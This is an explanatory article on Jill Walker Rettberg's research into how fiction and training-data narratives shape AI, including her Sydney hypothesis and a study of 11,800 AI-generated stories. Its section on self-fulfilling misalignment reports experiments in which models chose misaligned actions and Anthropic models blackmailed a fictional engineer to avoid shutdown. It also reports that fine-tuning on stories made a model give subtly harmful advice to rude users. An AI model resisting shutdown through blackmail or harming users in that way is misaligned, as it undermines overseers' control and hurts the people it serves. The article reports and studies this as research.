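# Jill Walker Rettberg on how stories and cultural narratives shape AI

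## Her position and its start in science fiction, up to 2021

Jill Walker Rettberg, born in 1971, is professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen in Norway and co-director of its Center for Digital Narrative. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text pick up plots and roles, as well as words and prejudices, from the stories they are trained on, and that fiction affects how people imagine AI. She trained in comparative literature, started a research blog, jill/txt, in 2000, and completed a doctorate on interactive fiction in 2003. She later wrote books about blogging and selfies. Her University of Bergen staff page, *Jill Walker Rettberg*, lists two large grants from the European Research Council, one for a project on machine vision (2018 to 2024) and one for AI STORIES (2024 to 2029), which studies narrative patterns in AI.

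A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text, called its training data, to predict and produce text. Rettberg (2023) explains in *Machine Vision* that a model no longer has access to the original material once training ends. It works with long lists of numbers that record features of that material, so it can reproduce a pattern without keeping a copy of any one text. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, for instance on human ratings, to change how it responds.

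Narratology is the branch of literary studies that examines how stories are built, including plot, roles and point of view. In *Machine Vision with Jill Walker Rettberg*, a November 2024 interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Rettberg gave the example of Bluebeard's locked room, where somebody will open the door once a character forbids it. Narrative archetypes are recurring story patterns, and Rettberg holds that they differ between cultures. AI researchers have mostly studied representational bias, the skewed or stereotyped portrayal of groups, such as assuming that nurses are women. Narrative homogenisation is the tendency of AI-generated stories to share one plot structure, whatever culture they are set in. In the public debate, the AI-risk argument is that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. Hype critique is the view that talk of all-powerful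 AI, hopeful or fearful, serves AI's makers and hides present harms.

### Three meanings of "stories shape AI"

The idea that stories shape AI can mean that they shape how the public and scholars imagine AI (the imagination claim), that they influence what engineers build (the design claim), or that stories in the training data shape what models produce (the training-data claim). The first claim needs evidence from readers, the second from engineers, and the third from the output of models. Rettberg has argued some of these claims more strongly than others.

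In *Machine Vision*, Rettberg explicitly writes that films, games and novels are important ways for people to think through situations that a new technology may bring. One example is an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a mother has her child fitted with an implant that lets the mother see everything the child sees and blurs whatever might upset the child. Viewers engage emotionally with the mother's choice, and Rettberg thinks textbooks and patents offer no such engagement. She bases this on her own reading of many works and does not report changes in audiences' opinions.

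The design claim is harder to find in her work. It does not appear in the introduction or conclusion of *Machine Vision*, or in her 2021 blog post *My talk on caring AIs in recent sci-fi novels*. Her framework would be compatible with the claim. She treats a technology as one participant in an "assemblage", a group of people, machines, laws and habits that act together, but she uses the idea mainly to explain why the same cameras have different effects in a Norwegian village and a Chicago suburb.

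She comes closer to saying this in conversation. On The Good Robot, she praised artists who generated images by computer before this was easy. She said that such work shows what could be possible, and that "often the technology follows". In *Off Center Episode 14* (Rettberg and Rettberg, 2025), her husband and colleague Scott Rettberg interviewed her about the book. She called the stories people tell about technology "really significant". Scott Rettberg then said that these stories shape how technology is made, and gave the example of the iPhone and the tricorder, a hand-held scanner in *Star Trek*. She answered "Yeah" and moved on to the old plot of the mad scientist whose creation turns on people.

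The boldest wording is in *Algorithmic narrativity* (2024), an article the two wrote together. The critic Raymond Williams had argued that television could succeed only once social and economic conditions were ready for it. Rettberg and Rettberg add aesthetic conditions, and hold that aesthetic innovation "precedes and is necessary to" technological advances. Their claim is about experiments in form, such as the machine for composing Latin verse that John Clark exhibited in 1845, rather than stories about AI. Also, an innovation can come before later advances without being necessary to them. The world quickly forgot Clark's machine, according to the Center for Digital Narrative's *What is algorithmic narrativity?*

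Other writers state the design claim outright. DeFalco, who studies robot fiction, reports that robot engineers often name *Star Wars*, Isaac Asimov's novels and Pixar films as inspiration for how their machines look and behave. According to the magazine Nautilus, Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing drones after starships in the novels of Iain M. Banks. These cases show that engineers read science fiction and like to cite it, but not whether they would have built something different without it.

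Rettberg has based her current project on the training-data claim. She called it her "basic hypothesis" on The Good Robot, and the final report of the Machine Vision project likewise describes AI STORIES as a test of a hypothesis. She developed the claim after ChatGPT appeared, partly through her account of the Microsoft chatbot Sydney. In 2021 she was still studying fictional AI in novels.

### The Cambridge talk

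Rettberg began reading these novels to find depictions of machine vision, meaning technologies such as facial recognition, drones and augmented reality. She and a team at Bergen were building a database of creative works that use or depict these technologies. Rettberg, Kronman and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Representations of machine vision technologies in artworks, games and narratives*. It covers 500 works: 77 digital games, 190 artworks, and 233 films, novels and other narratives. The team analysed 874 situations in these works in which a machine vision technology is central. Rettberg read dozens of science fiction novels for the database and kept finding AI characters who cared about people.

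In October 2021 she presented eleven such novels at a conference in Cambridge. She describes the handout, *Artificial Intelligence is Social and Embodied* (Rettberg, 2021), as work in progress. It opens with the question of whether AI can have feelings. Her answer for existing systems is no. Siri and Alexa do not miss absent users or take offence. She then quotes a typical dismissal by Scheutz (2011), who argued that robots lack the computational mechanisms for caring, largely because nobody knows what those mechanisms would be. Rettberg disputes the underlying assumption that care must depend on mechanisms inside one individual. She says care is always a relation, though it need not be mutual or emotional. For example, a child cares for a teddy bear that cannot care back, and a doctor often cares for a patient without love.

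For the talk, she chose novels in which a central character is a sentient AI in a mutual, emotional and caring relationship with a human. She classified them as follows.

| Novel | AI character | Role | Mutual care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becky Chambers, *A Closed and Common Orbit* | Sidra; Owl | Friend, parent | Yes |
| Annalee Newitz, *Autonomous* | Paladin; Med | Lovers | Yes |
| Martha Wells, *Murderbot* series | Murderbot | Friend | Yes |
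| Neal Shusterman, *Thunderhead* | Thunderhead | God | No |
| Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, *The Salvage Crew* | Amber Rose 348 | Boss, friend | Yes |
| Ian McEwan, *Machines Like Me* | Adam | Toy, friend, rival | Uncertain |
| Carole Stivers, *The Mother Code* | Rosie | Parent | Yes |
| Bjørn Vatne, *Død og oppstandelse* | Oda | Lover | Yes |
| William Gibson, *Agency* | Eunice | Friend | Yes |
| S. B. Divya, *Machinehood* | Welga/dakini | Entwined | Yes |
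| Kazuo Ishiguro, *Klara and the Sun* | Klara | Friend, doll | Perhaps not |

By her own coding, then, three of the eleven do not clearly meet the condition of mutual care.

Rettberg contrasts these books with older stories about AI. She cites Kanta Dihal's chapter in *AI Narratives* (2020), a collection Dihal edited with Stephen Cave and Sarah Dillon. Dihal notes how common the AI rebellion is in popular stories of the English-speaking West. Other chapters show that writers have cast AI as a slave or servant since the first stories about it. Rettberg argues that people who imagine AI as a servant expect it either to obey passively or to rebel, while imagining it as a companion makes mutual love and care possible. None of the eleven novels contains an uprising, and most of the novelists narrate at least partly from the AI's point of view.

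The contrast is less clear within the novels because most of them, as Rettberg points out, depict societies that treat AIs as property or indentured servants. Friendship with an AI is a private exception in these societies. The AI characters escape their servitude in various ways, but the protagonists do not consider that the arrangement itself could change.

*A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016) fits Rettberg's argument best. Sidra, an AI made to run a spaceship, has to learn to live in a humanlike body. The unfamiliar sensory input overwhelms her, and Rettberg compares the portrayal to that of a neurodiverse human. The book's other AI, Owl, raises a human girl, and the two come to love each other. Sidra's feelings depend on her body, and Owl's relationship with the girl depends on their years of living together. The story works without Chambers explaining the circuitry that would make either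 possible.

Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is a harder case. The narrator, Klara, is a robot whom a mother buys as a friend for her sick daughter Josie. Rettberg calls her the most mechanical narrator of the group because she observes and analyses, and often misunderstands what people feel. Real Life's *Routine Care*, an essay on care robots in fiction, finds that Ishiguro never makes clear whether Klara can feel at all. Near the end Klara concludes that there was something special about Josie, and that "it was inside those who loved her". Like Rettberg, Klara looks for what matters in the relationships between people. This creates a difficulty for Rettberg, because a doll can be loved too, so a reader can accept everything Klara says and still not know whether she cares about anyone.

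The AI in *Thunderhead* (2018) governs the Earth, so it doesn't fit the pairing of servant and companion. It watches everyone through cameras worldwide and insists that this is care, not surveillance, because it observes only to serve. Rettberg lists its role as "God" and its care as running one way. She returned to the book at length in *Machine Vision*, where she likened the Thunderhead's watchfulness to that of parents over small children. She found it loving but "rather arrogant", in a society that seems to leave no room for human autonomy. She compared it with what she had learned at school in Norway, where the Nazi occupiers used population registers to find and deport Jews. She also admitted that, living with a trusted and convenient Norwegian state, she could almost see why people might love such a ruler.

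Rettberg concludes from the novels, as her title states, that a theory of AI should treat it as social and embodied. Much of her argument draws on theories of emotion. Sara Ahmed, a scholar of emotion, holds that feelings arise between people rather than belonging to individuals. Affect theorists hold that the body reacts before a person knows why, and that emotion grows out of the reaction. Together, these ideas imply that care emerges from a creature's relationships and physical experience of the world. An AI would then be embodied through its physical means of sensing, interpreting and acting, and social through its relationships and the social data it learns from.

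### What the eleven novels can support

Rettberg described caring AIs as increasingly common and as a turn away from earlier science fiction, which tended to emphasise hatred and anger in machines. Her sample cannot show this because she picked the novels for their caring AIs. Showing a trend would require the share of such characters among all novels about AI, year by year. The database she and her colleagues built is a poor substitute for that data, since they included works that feature machine vision, whatever else the works contain. Just over half of its 500 works date from 2016 to 2021 and only 34 from before 2000, so most themes would look recent in it. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, also observes that some of the earliest science fiction about living with machines portrayed them as caregivers, and Rettberg herself discusses Richard Brautigan's 1967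 poem about "machines of loving grace". The lack of uprisings in her novels is also weak evidence, because selecting for affection between humans and AIs will leave out most of the books in which the AIs revolt.

The sample is also geographically narrow. Her handout links nine of the eleven novels, wholly or partly, to the United States or Britain. That matters when she writes about how "we" imagine AI. In *Who Sees with Machines?*, a largely favourable review of the 2023 book, Michelsen (2024) objects that its "we" sometimes refers only to people in a position like Rettberg's.

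The novels show that a story centred on an AI need not be about rebellion, since several recent novelists have worked out other plots in detail. This supports only the part of the imagination claim about what stories make available. It would take surveys or interviews to find out whether *Klara and the Sun* changes what its readers expect of real AI, and the talk includes neither.

The novels are not evidence about real machines, because Chambers imagined Sidra's distress. Rettberg does not claim they are. She calls fictional caring AIs a "useful metaphor" for thinking through how actual AIs are social and embodied, and she leaves open whether an AI could ever really care. In the 2023 book she wrote that sentient AI is "still firmly fiction". The metaphor is weak in one respect, because the theories she borrows explain how feeling passes between creatures that already feel. Putting a machine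 into such a relationship does not show that the machine feels anything. "Embodied" is also a very broad term here, since it covers both Sidra's single body and the Thunderhead's worldwide network of cameras. By that definition, any computer with a sensor and some way of acting has a body.

Another objection is political. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton (2024) asks readers to imagine a place with daily massacres where a genre of storytelling invites empathy with the murderers' weapons. If the comparison is fair, sympathy for a lovable AI draws attention away from the people whom real systems hurt. Rettberg was aware of this problem. In the handout she asks whether a relationship with an AI is really one with a corporation, or with capitalism itself, and in *Machine Vision* she compares the Thunderhead's cameras with the sensors that Amazon has placed in homes,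 shops and delivery vans.

In the part of the talk most relevant to real systems, Rettberg noted that bias in AI often comes more from the datasets than from the algorithms. She suggested that datasets about humans are a kind of machine-readable map of social relations, perhaps even of feelings between people. On this view, a system's prejudices are more social than technical in origin. In 2021 she had in mind records of people and their ties to one another, and did not yet mention the plots of stories as something a machine might learn.

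## From stories about AI to stories inside AI, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a blog post the following week, Rettberg concluded that the chatbot was "multilingual but monocultural". It answered questions in Norwegian better than she had expected, but she thought it still drew its knowledge and values from English-language texts and from a small group of contractors in the United States.

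OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Rettberg worked from the company's 2020 account of GPT-3, an earlier model in the same series. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on five collections of text: Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web; WebText2, pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes; two sets of books that OpenAI did not identify; and the English Wikipedia. OpenAI did not sample these in proportion to their size. WebText2 held about 4% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) but supplied 22% of the text used in training, so each of its tokens counted about 5.5 times as much as it would have under proportional sampling. Common Crawl still supplied the most, about 60%.

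Rettberg used an audit of a filtered version of Common Crawl, by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, to find out where web pages come from. Just over half of the pages (51.3%) were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. A filter meant to keep out pornography and slurs had also removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and of text about LGBTQ+ people. These figures are only a rough guide to GPT-3's training data, because Google had built the audited dataset for a different model and kept only pages in English. A server's location is also weak evidence of where the writer lives.

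In the last step, fine-tuning, OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own, then trained the model towards the answers they preferred. Rettberg said these contractors were in the United States, but OpenAI's paper on the method describes them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, working from instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. Any American influence at this stage probably came more from those instructions than from the contractors' backgrounds.

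Two of her technical details also need correcting. She treated the training data as English and assumed that ChatGPT translated it into Norwegian as it answered. But about 7% of the words in GPT-3's data were in other languages, including some Norwegian. She also described the model's internal map of words as having billions of axes, one for each parameter. GPT-3 did have 175 billion parameters, but these are the adjustable numbers in the whole network, and the model represented each token by a list of only 12,288 numbers. Her main point still holds, because about 93% of the words were English.

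Rettberg did not expect the monoculture to last. Users worldwide were rating ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI knew each user's country and device type. She predicted that the company would learn what each group preferred, so that Norwegians might get an AI with Norwegian values without building their own. That would work only if OpenAI kept different groups' ratings separate, because pooled ratings would pull the model towards its average user. A year later, she warned that AI models could flatten cultural differences before anyone understood what was happening.

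Most of the post is about values and which words appear near each other. Rettberg quoted a self-published novel and pointed out that it would give a model examples of "girl" close to "yelling" and "stupid". She also noticed that ChatGPT kept defaulting to American genres, such as the formulaic school essay and the self-help answer. This observation was about form, which became the subject of her next project.

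### Sydney and the AI STORIES hypothesis

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new Bing search chatbot, internally code-named Sydney, to a limited group of testers. During a two-hour conversation it told New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him, and many readers wondered whether it was sentient or had gone mad. In *AI STORIES*, the proposal that won her the European grant, Rettberg (2023) argued that it was neither. She wrote that a declaration of love is "exactly the sort of thing" one would expect from an AI in a story. People have written many such stories, and a model that continues a text in likely ways can produce the same scene. (The proposal misdates Sydney's release to January.)

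This explains the line without attributing feelings to Sydney, but it is hard to confirm from one conversation. Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, and that question invites a confession. Microsoft's fine-tuning may also have contributed. Separating these causes would require comparing Sydney with a version trained without love stories about machines.

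The project's hypothesis extends beyond Sydney. Stories appear throughout the training data, in news reports, marketing copy and social media posts as well as novels. They follow patterns, such as a character breaking a promise made at the start or a hero coming home changed by a journey. Rettberg proposes that a model learns these patterns along with grammar and reuses them when it writes, including for readers in cultures where the patterns did not originate. Because American texts in English dominate the data, American patterns should dominate the output, and they could appear even in stories written in faultless Norwegian.

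For the project, Rettberg asked how narrative archetypes in training data shape what models do and produce, and how far archetypes from different cultures make the models culturally specific.

She distinguishes this from the representational bias that computer scientists had already documented, such as the assumption that nurses are women. That kind of bias depends on which words appear near each other. A plot is harder to learn because a character may break a promise a hundred pages after making it, in entirely different words. The word map in her 2022 post could not have represented a plot, because it came from an older type of system that gave each word a single fixed position. Models like GPT-3 compute a new representation of each word from the text before it, so they can in principle track where they are in a story.

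Rettberg calls her hypothesis "in a sense structuralist". Structuralists looked for shared patterns beneath the surface of stories. Vladimir Propp, for example, broke Russian folk tales down into 31 recurring actions in 1928 (the proposal gives 27). She also cites Joseph Campbell, who found a single hero's journey in myths from around the world, but rejects the idea that any archetype is universal. In her view, the patterns belong to nations or other cultural groups, overlap and change over time, and people parody and rebel against them.

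Her main example is *Folk og røvere i Kardemomme by*, a children's book and musical by Thorbjørn Egner that nearly everyone who grew up in Norway after 1950 knows. Three comical robbers steal food because they are hungry and do not understand that they need to work. After they are caught, a kind police officer and the townsfolk reform them, and they later save the town from a fire. Rettberg contrasts this with Hollywood, where heist films glorify criminals and Disney villains die at the end. She argues that the Norwegian story supports a justice system that puts rehabilitation ahead of punishment.

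The example shows what an imported plot would look like. If a model writes a Norwegian children's story in which the robbers come to a bad end, checking its grammar and vocabulary would not reveal the change. The example is weak evidence about the two cultures, because it compares one Norwegian story with two Hollywood patterns that already conflict with each other, and Disney has reformed thieves too, such as Flynn Rider in *Tangled*. The proposal also does not show that Egner's robbers influenced Norwegian prisons. The story and the prisons could both come from attitudes that Norwegians already held.

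### How she planned to test it

The European Research Council funded the project under its 2023 call for advanced grants, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The plan begins with theory and a study of the datasets, followed by tests on Scandinavian, Australian and either Indian or Nigerian stories. One method is to prompt existing models in many ways and analyse the results, which Rettberg has since done with 11,800 AI-generated stories. The other is to train new models on a single kind of narrative, such as Norwegian folktales, Indigenous Australian climate fiction or fan fiction about the Norwegian television series *SKAM*, and see whether that narrative's patterns reappear.

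Training new models tests cause and effect better than prompting a commercial one. Prompting can show that a model's stories resemble one another, but the cause might be the training data, the fine-tuning or the wording of the prompt. If models differ only in their training data, any difference in their output must come from that data. Rettberg also planned to use analysts who did not know what the project was about, so that they would not find archetypes simply because they expected to. She called the early evidence "compelling", but it was mainly the observation that both the training data and the output contain narrative elements. She acknowledged that the research might disprove her hypothesis.

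### Experiments with stories about AI

AI safety researchers have since run experiments of this kind for their own reasons. They worry that a model trained on many texts about AI deceiving or overthrowing people will learn that AIs behave this way, and act accordingly. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers intended. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, helped to popularise the term in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). The idea is close to Rettberg's reading of Sydney, but it concerns what texts say about AI, not the shape of their plots.

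In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents, while others came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

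| Text about AI in the training data | Matched scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Matched scenarios, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures after fine-tuning are for models that had also been told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to the textbook scenarios and remained after fine-tuning. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The added misbehaviour made no difference on the textbook scenarios, and after fine-tuning that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added the bad examples only at the very end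 of the initial training, the rate on matched scenarios rose to 74% and was still 43% after fine-tuning.

The result most relevant to Rettberg is in an appendix, where Tice and colleagues tried fiction by itself. This included 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Fiction worked much less well than their main set of targeted synthetic documents, which mixed research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. They suggest that this is because much of the text in fiction is scenery and plot, and that their models may have been too small to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes choices. If plots were as powerful as Rettberg supposes, one might have expected the stories to have a larger effect, although the test measured only choices between two actions.

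Results were less encouraging for larger models. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, then on reasoning about mathematics and code. The expected differences appeared on the multiple-choice questions, but they were smaller. In more realistic conversations, documents in which the AI behaved well and documents in which it behaved badly mostly had similar effects, and both versions of the model did at least as well as one trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved.

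Later training can also stop a model from acting on what it has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter of rules, even when another choice would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

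AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes the general case that later training affects a model's behavior more than the stories in its data do. The group publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, so it has an interest in the answer. It points out that Claude behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like the Terminator, despite the films and novels in its data. The group adds that if bad stories had a strong effect, good ones should too, and developers could supply millions of them.

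In tests in 2025, some of Anthropic's models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that a model in this situation treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on training text about AI, "most likely" science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Anthropic's public statement was firmer, mainly blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

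The remedy drew on the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. In January 2026 the company replaced an earlier list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. Kutasov and colleagues had language models write many documents about the constitution, along with fictional stories in which an AI lives up to it, and trained experimental models on both. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters handling difficult conversations calmly or setting healthy boundaries, and narrated their thoughts. None of these stories was specifically about blackmail, but adding them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

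This is the best evidence so far that fiction can change how a large model behaves. It does not show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a good story may help whatever the cause was. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas also worked, reducing misbehaviour in similar tests to about 3% or lower without any fiction. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure which features of the stories mattered.

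In a related experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The models ended up with different values. The earlier text can therefore determine what a model learns from later examples, although the ship experiment showed that a few contrary examples can undo its effect.

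For Rettberg, the constitution raises a question she had asked about OpenAI's contractors in her 2022 post. A company that writes a character for its AI and trains the model on stories about that character has to decide what counts as good conduct. Setting boundaries and managing self-criticism, for instance, are ideals from modern psychology, and a Norwegian folktale might offer others. Anthropic's experiments measured blackmail and sabotage, so they do not show whether the stories also made the model's writing more American.

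### Does the hypothesis need the parrot?

In her proposal, Rettberg calls large language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without understanding their meaning. She writes that models only identify statistical patterns and do not understand or interpret language. For this reason, she suggests that a purely structuralist reading may suit them, though she concedes that it is too crude for human storytellers, who, unlike models, can resist and rework the patterns they inherit.

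AI can no longer be well described as "simply" identifying patterns, though people can still argue about whether it understands anything. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. The model could not have repeated the answer from its training data, because the answer wasn't there.

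Her hypothesis does not need the premise, and may be stronger without it. It requires a model to learn regularities more abstract than sequences of words, which a parrot in the strict sense could not do. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers tested for this kind of learning by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In only 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. The topics were new, so the model could not have been repeating the characters' words.

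In another set of stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets but showed a dislike of them only through body language. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over one involving emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 66% for a model trained on stories whose characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. Models also adopted habits from some characters more than others. In one comparison, they picked up a habit from a helpful character in about 50% of conversations and from a dismissive one in about 10%.

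These results support Rettberg's claim that models learn roles as well as words. The helper is one of the roles Propp identified in folk tales. The results do not yet support her claim about plots, because the stories in *Story Imprinting* are 500 to 1,000 words long and have no clear plot. The stories were also introduced through fine-tuning, where a small amount of text has far more influence than it would among the billions of pages used in earlier training. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues, much as Rettberg does, that training on narrative-rich text probably embeds narrative structures that resurface in long conversations, but it too infers this partly from what fine-tuning can do.

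Giving up the parrot metaphor would change what Rettberg should expect to find. The metaphor implies that a model repeats the dominant plot because it has no alternative. A more capable model may be able to write the Norwegian plot and still produce the American one unless someone asks for something else. Comparing what a model writes by default with what it writes when a user describes the tradition they want would help distinguish the two cases.

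## Testing the idea on AI-generated stories, 2024 to 2026

Rettberg's first large test covered only what a model writes by default. In January 2025, she and Hermann Wigers, a colleague in Bergen, generated 11,800 short stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was one of those behind ChatGPT. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), they report that the stories overwhelmingly share one plot, whichever country the prompt named.

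### How the study worked

The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story". A script replaced {demonym} with "Norwegian", "Angolan" and so on, using Statistics Norway's list of countries and territories. Places without a demonym, such as the uninhabited Heard Island, were left out. In February, Rettberg and Wigers added 50 stories with no nationality in the prompt, which brought the dataset to 11,850 stories.

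They included the odd word "potential" in the prompt because, in early tests without it, the model had often summarised an existing novel. When they later tried leaving it out, the model usually wrote in each country's language, and they wanted English to make the analysis easier. Even with "potential", most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were in those languages.

The dataset runs to almost 20 million words, about as much as 200 novels, so the researchers combined counting with close reading. They used software to count words and recurring phrases. They used gpt-4o-mini to extract each protagonist's name and summarise each story in 50 words, and a second model to label the emotion of each summary. The second model was trained on tweets and had no label for neutral text, so they used its results mainly to spot countries whose stories stood out. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American,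 Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many others. After about ten stories from a country, she found that the rest repeated the same material. Colleagues from several countries also read stories set in places they knew.

### The plot

In the typical American story, a woman comes back to her small hometown after some stressful years in the city. An old friend or neighbour tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to tear down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers its pride in its heritage, and she decides to stay. In a Ghanaian story, the young people of a village have forgotten its traditions because of their smartphones, and the protagonist revives the place with a festival of traditional dance. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village for an education, but many of them return. The stories contain almost no romance,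 and the most frequent word across the dataset is "heart".

The Norwegian stories show how the model adapts this plot to a country. A young woman, usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, lives in a village by a fjord or has just returned to it. Her grandmother's tale or an old map prompts her to walk into the forest, where she meets its guardian spirit. The spirit warns her that people and nature are out of balance, or that developers or extreme weather threaten the village. She rallies the villagers or comes to terms with herself, and the village becomes an example of unity or sustainability. Twenty of the 50 stories are titled "The Whispering Pines".

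Rettberg and Wigers note that much of this is foreign to Norway. Freya is a very rare name there, and deep pine forests do not usually grow beside fjords. They also compare the plot with the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which Askeladden ("Ash Lad") leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He never thinks of going home or organises a festival. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prompt did not ask for a folktale. Recent Norwegian short stories would be a better standard, but the study does not include any.

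The Palestinian and Israeli stories differ more in content. Olive trees appear in nearly all the Palestinian ones, and the characters often "stand together" or "stand firm". In one, soldiers with batons attack a group of young men in a grove. The villagers respond with peaceful marches, tree planting and a festival, but the soldiers return, and the story ends with the struggle unresolved. The Israeli stories mostly keep war in the background and give the protagonist a vaguer opponent, such as a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. Nationality therefore affects more than the setting in these two sets, although the characters still usually respond to trouble by organising the community.

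### Why they call it a separate bias

Rettberg and Wigers place representational bias at the level of "surface narration", the literary scholar Hannes Bajohr's term for text that is coherent from sentence to sentence but not as a whole. They argue that a second bias affects plot structure, and that researchers should look for it separately.

The distinction is useful in practice. A developer could correct the Norwegian stories by giving the heroine a more common name and replacing the pines with a ferry quay and a salmon farm. A test for stereotypes would then detect fewer of them, but the heroine would still come home, hear about a threat and bring the village together.

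Rettberg and Wigers worry about what happens when people use such models for their own writing. They cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing closer to Western norms. That experiment is better evidence of an effect on people than the 11,800 stories are, because no human writer helped produce the stories.

### What might have caused it

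The evidence for repetition within a country is strong. Besides the 20 stories called "The Whispering Pines", 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train". But this only shows that one model varies little when it receives the same prompt 50 times. The claim about cultures depends on similarity between countries, for which the evidence is weaker. The counts cover words and phrases, while Rettberg identified the plot by reading. She read four sets closely, a total of 200 stories, which is under 2% of the 11,800, and the article gives no figure for how many of the 11,800 follow the plot. The 50-word summaries would make such a count fairly easy.

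Rettberg and Wigers note that the prompt may be one cause. Asking for a "Norwegian story" may lead to a display of heritage where asking for a story about a Norwegian dentist would not. The 50 stories without a nationality could help settle this. If they also centre on a small town and its lost traditions, the request for something national cannot be the whole explanation. These stories are in the public dataset, but the article does not describe them.

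Fine-tuning is another possible cause. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for violent, sexual and extremist material, and Rettberg and Wigers note that many novels depend on these subjects. They suspect that both this training and the filtering of the original data made the stories bland. Their account of the fine-tuning is partly unreliable, because they mistake gpt-4o-mini for one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models and rely on a document about that series.

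They think the homecoming plot most likely comes from American popular culture. The training data probably included self-published romances and summaries of Hallmark television films. A New York Times analysis of 424 Hallmark films found that the heroine returns to her hometown in 40% of them. This resemblance does not prove that the plot came from those texts. Hallmark films are love stories, and a model that copied them should have copied the romance too. The model also seems to use the homecoming more often than Hallmark does, so something must have amplified or selected the pattern. Giving an open model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the sameness existed before fine-tuning.

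Rettberg and Wigers also write that language models identify correlations rather than causes, so it is "not surprising" that the models' stories favour stability over change. This explanation would apply to every language model, but later work on newer models gives reason to doubt it.

The journal Open Research Europe publishes articles before peer review. The 29 July 2025 version of Rettberg and Wigers's article has no reviewers' reports.

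### Other models and human writers

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with human fiction in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 short stories from published anthologies and had a language model write a prompt that could have led to each one. Five newer models then wrote stories from the same prompts: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash also answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time, and on a sample its answers agreed well with those of human readers.

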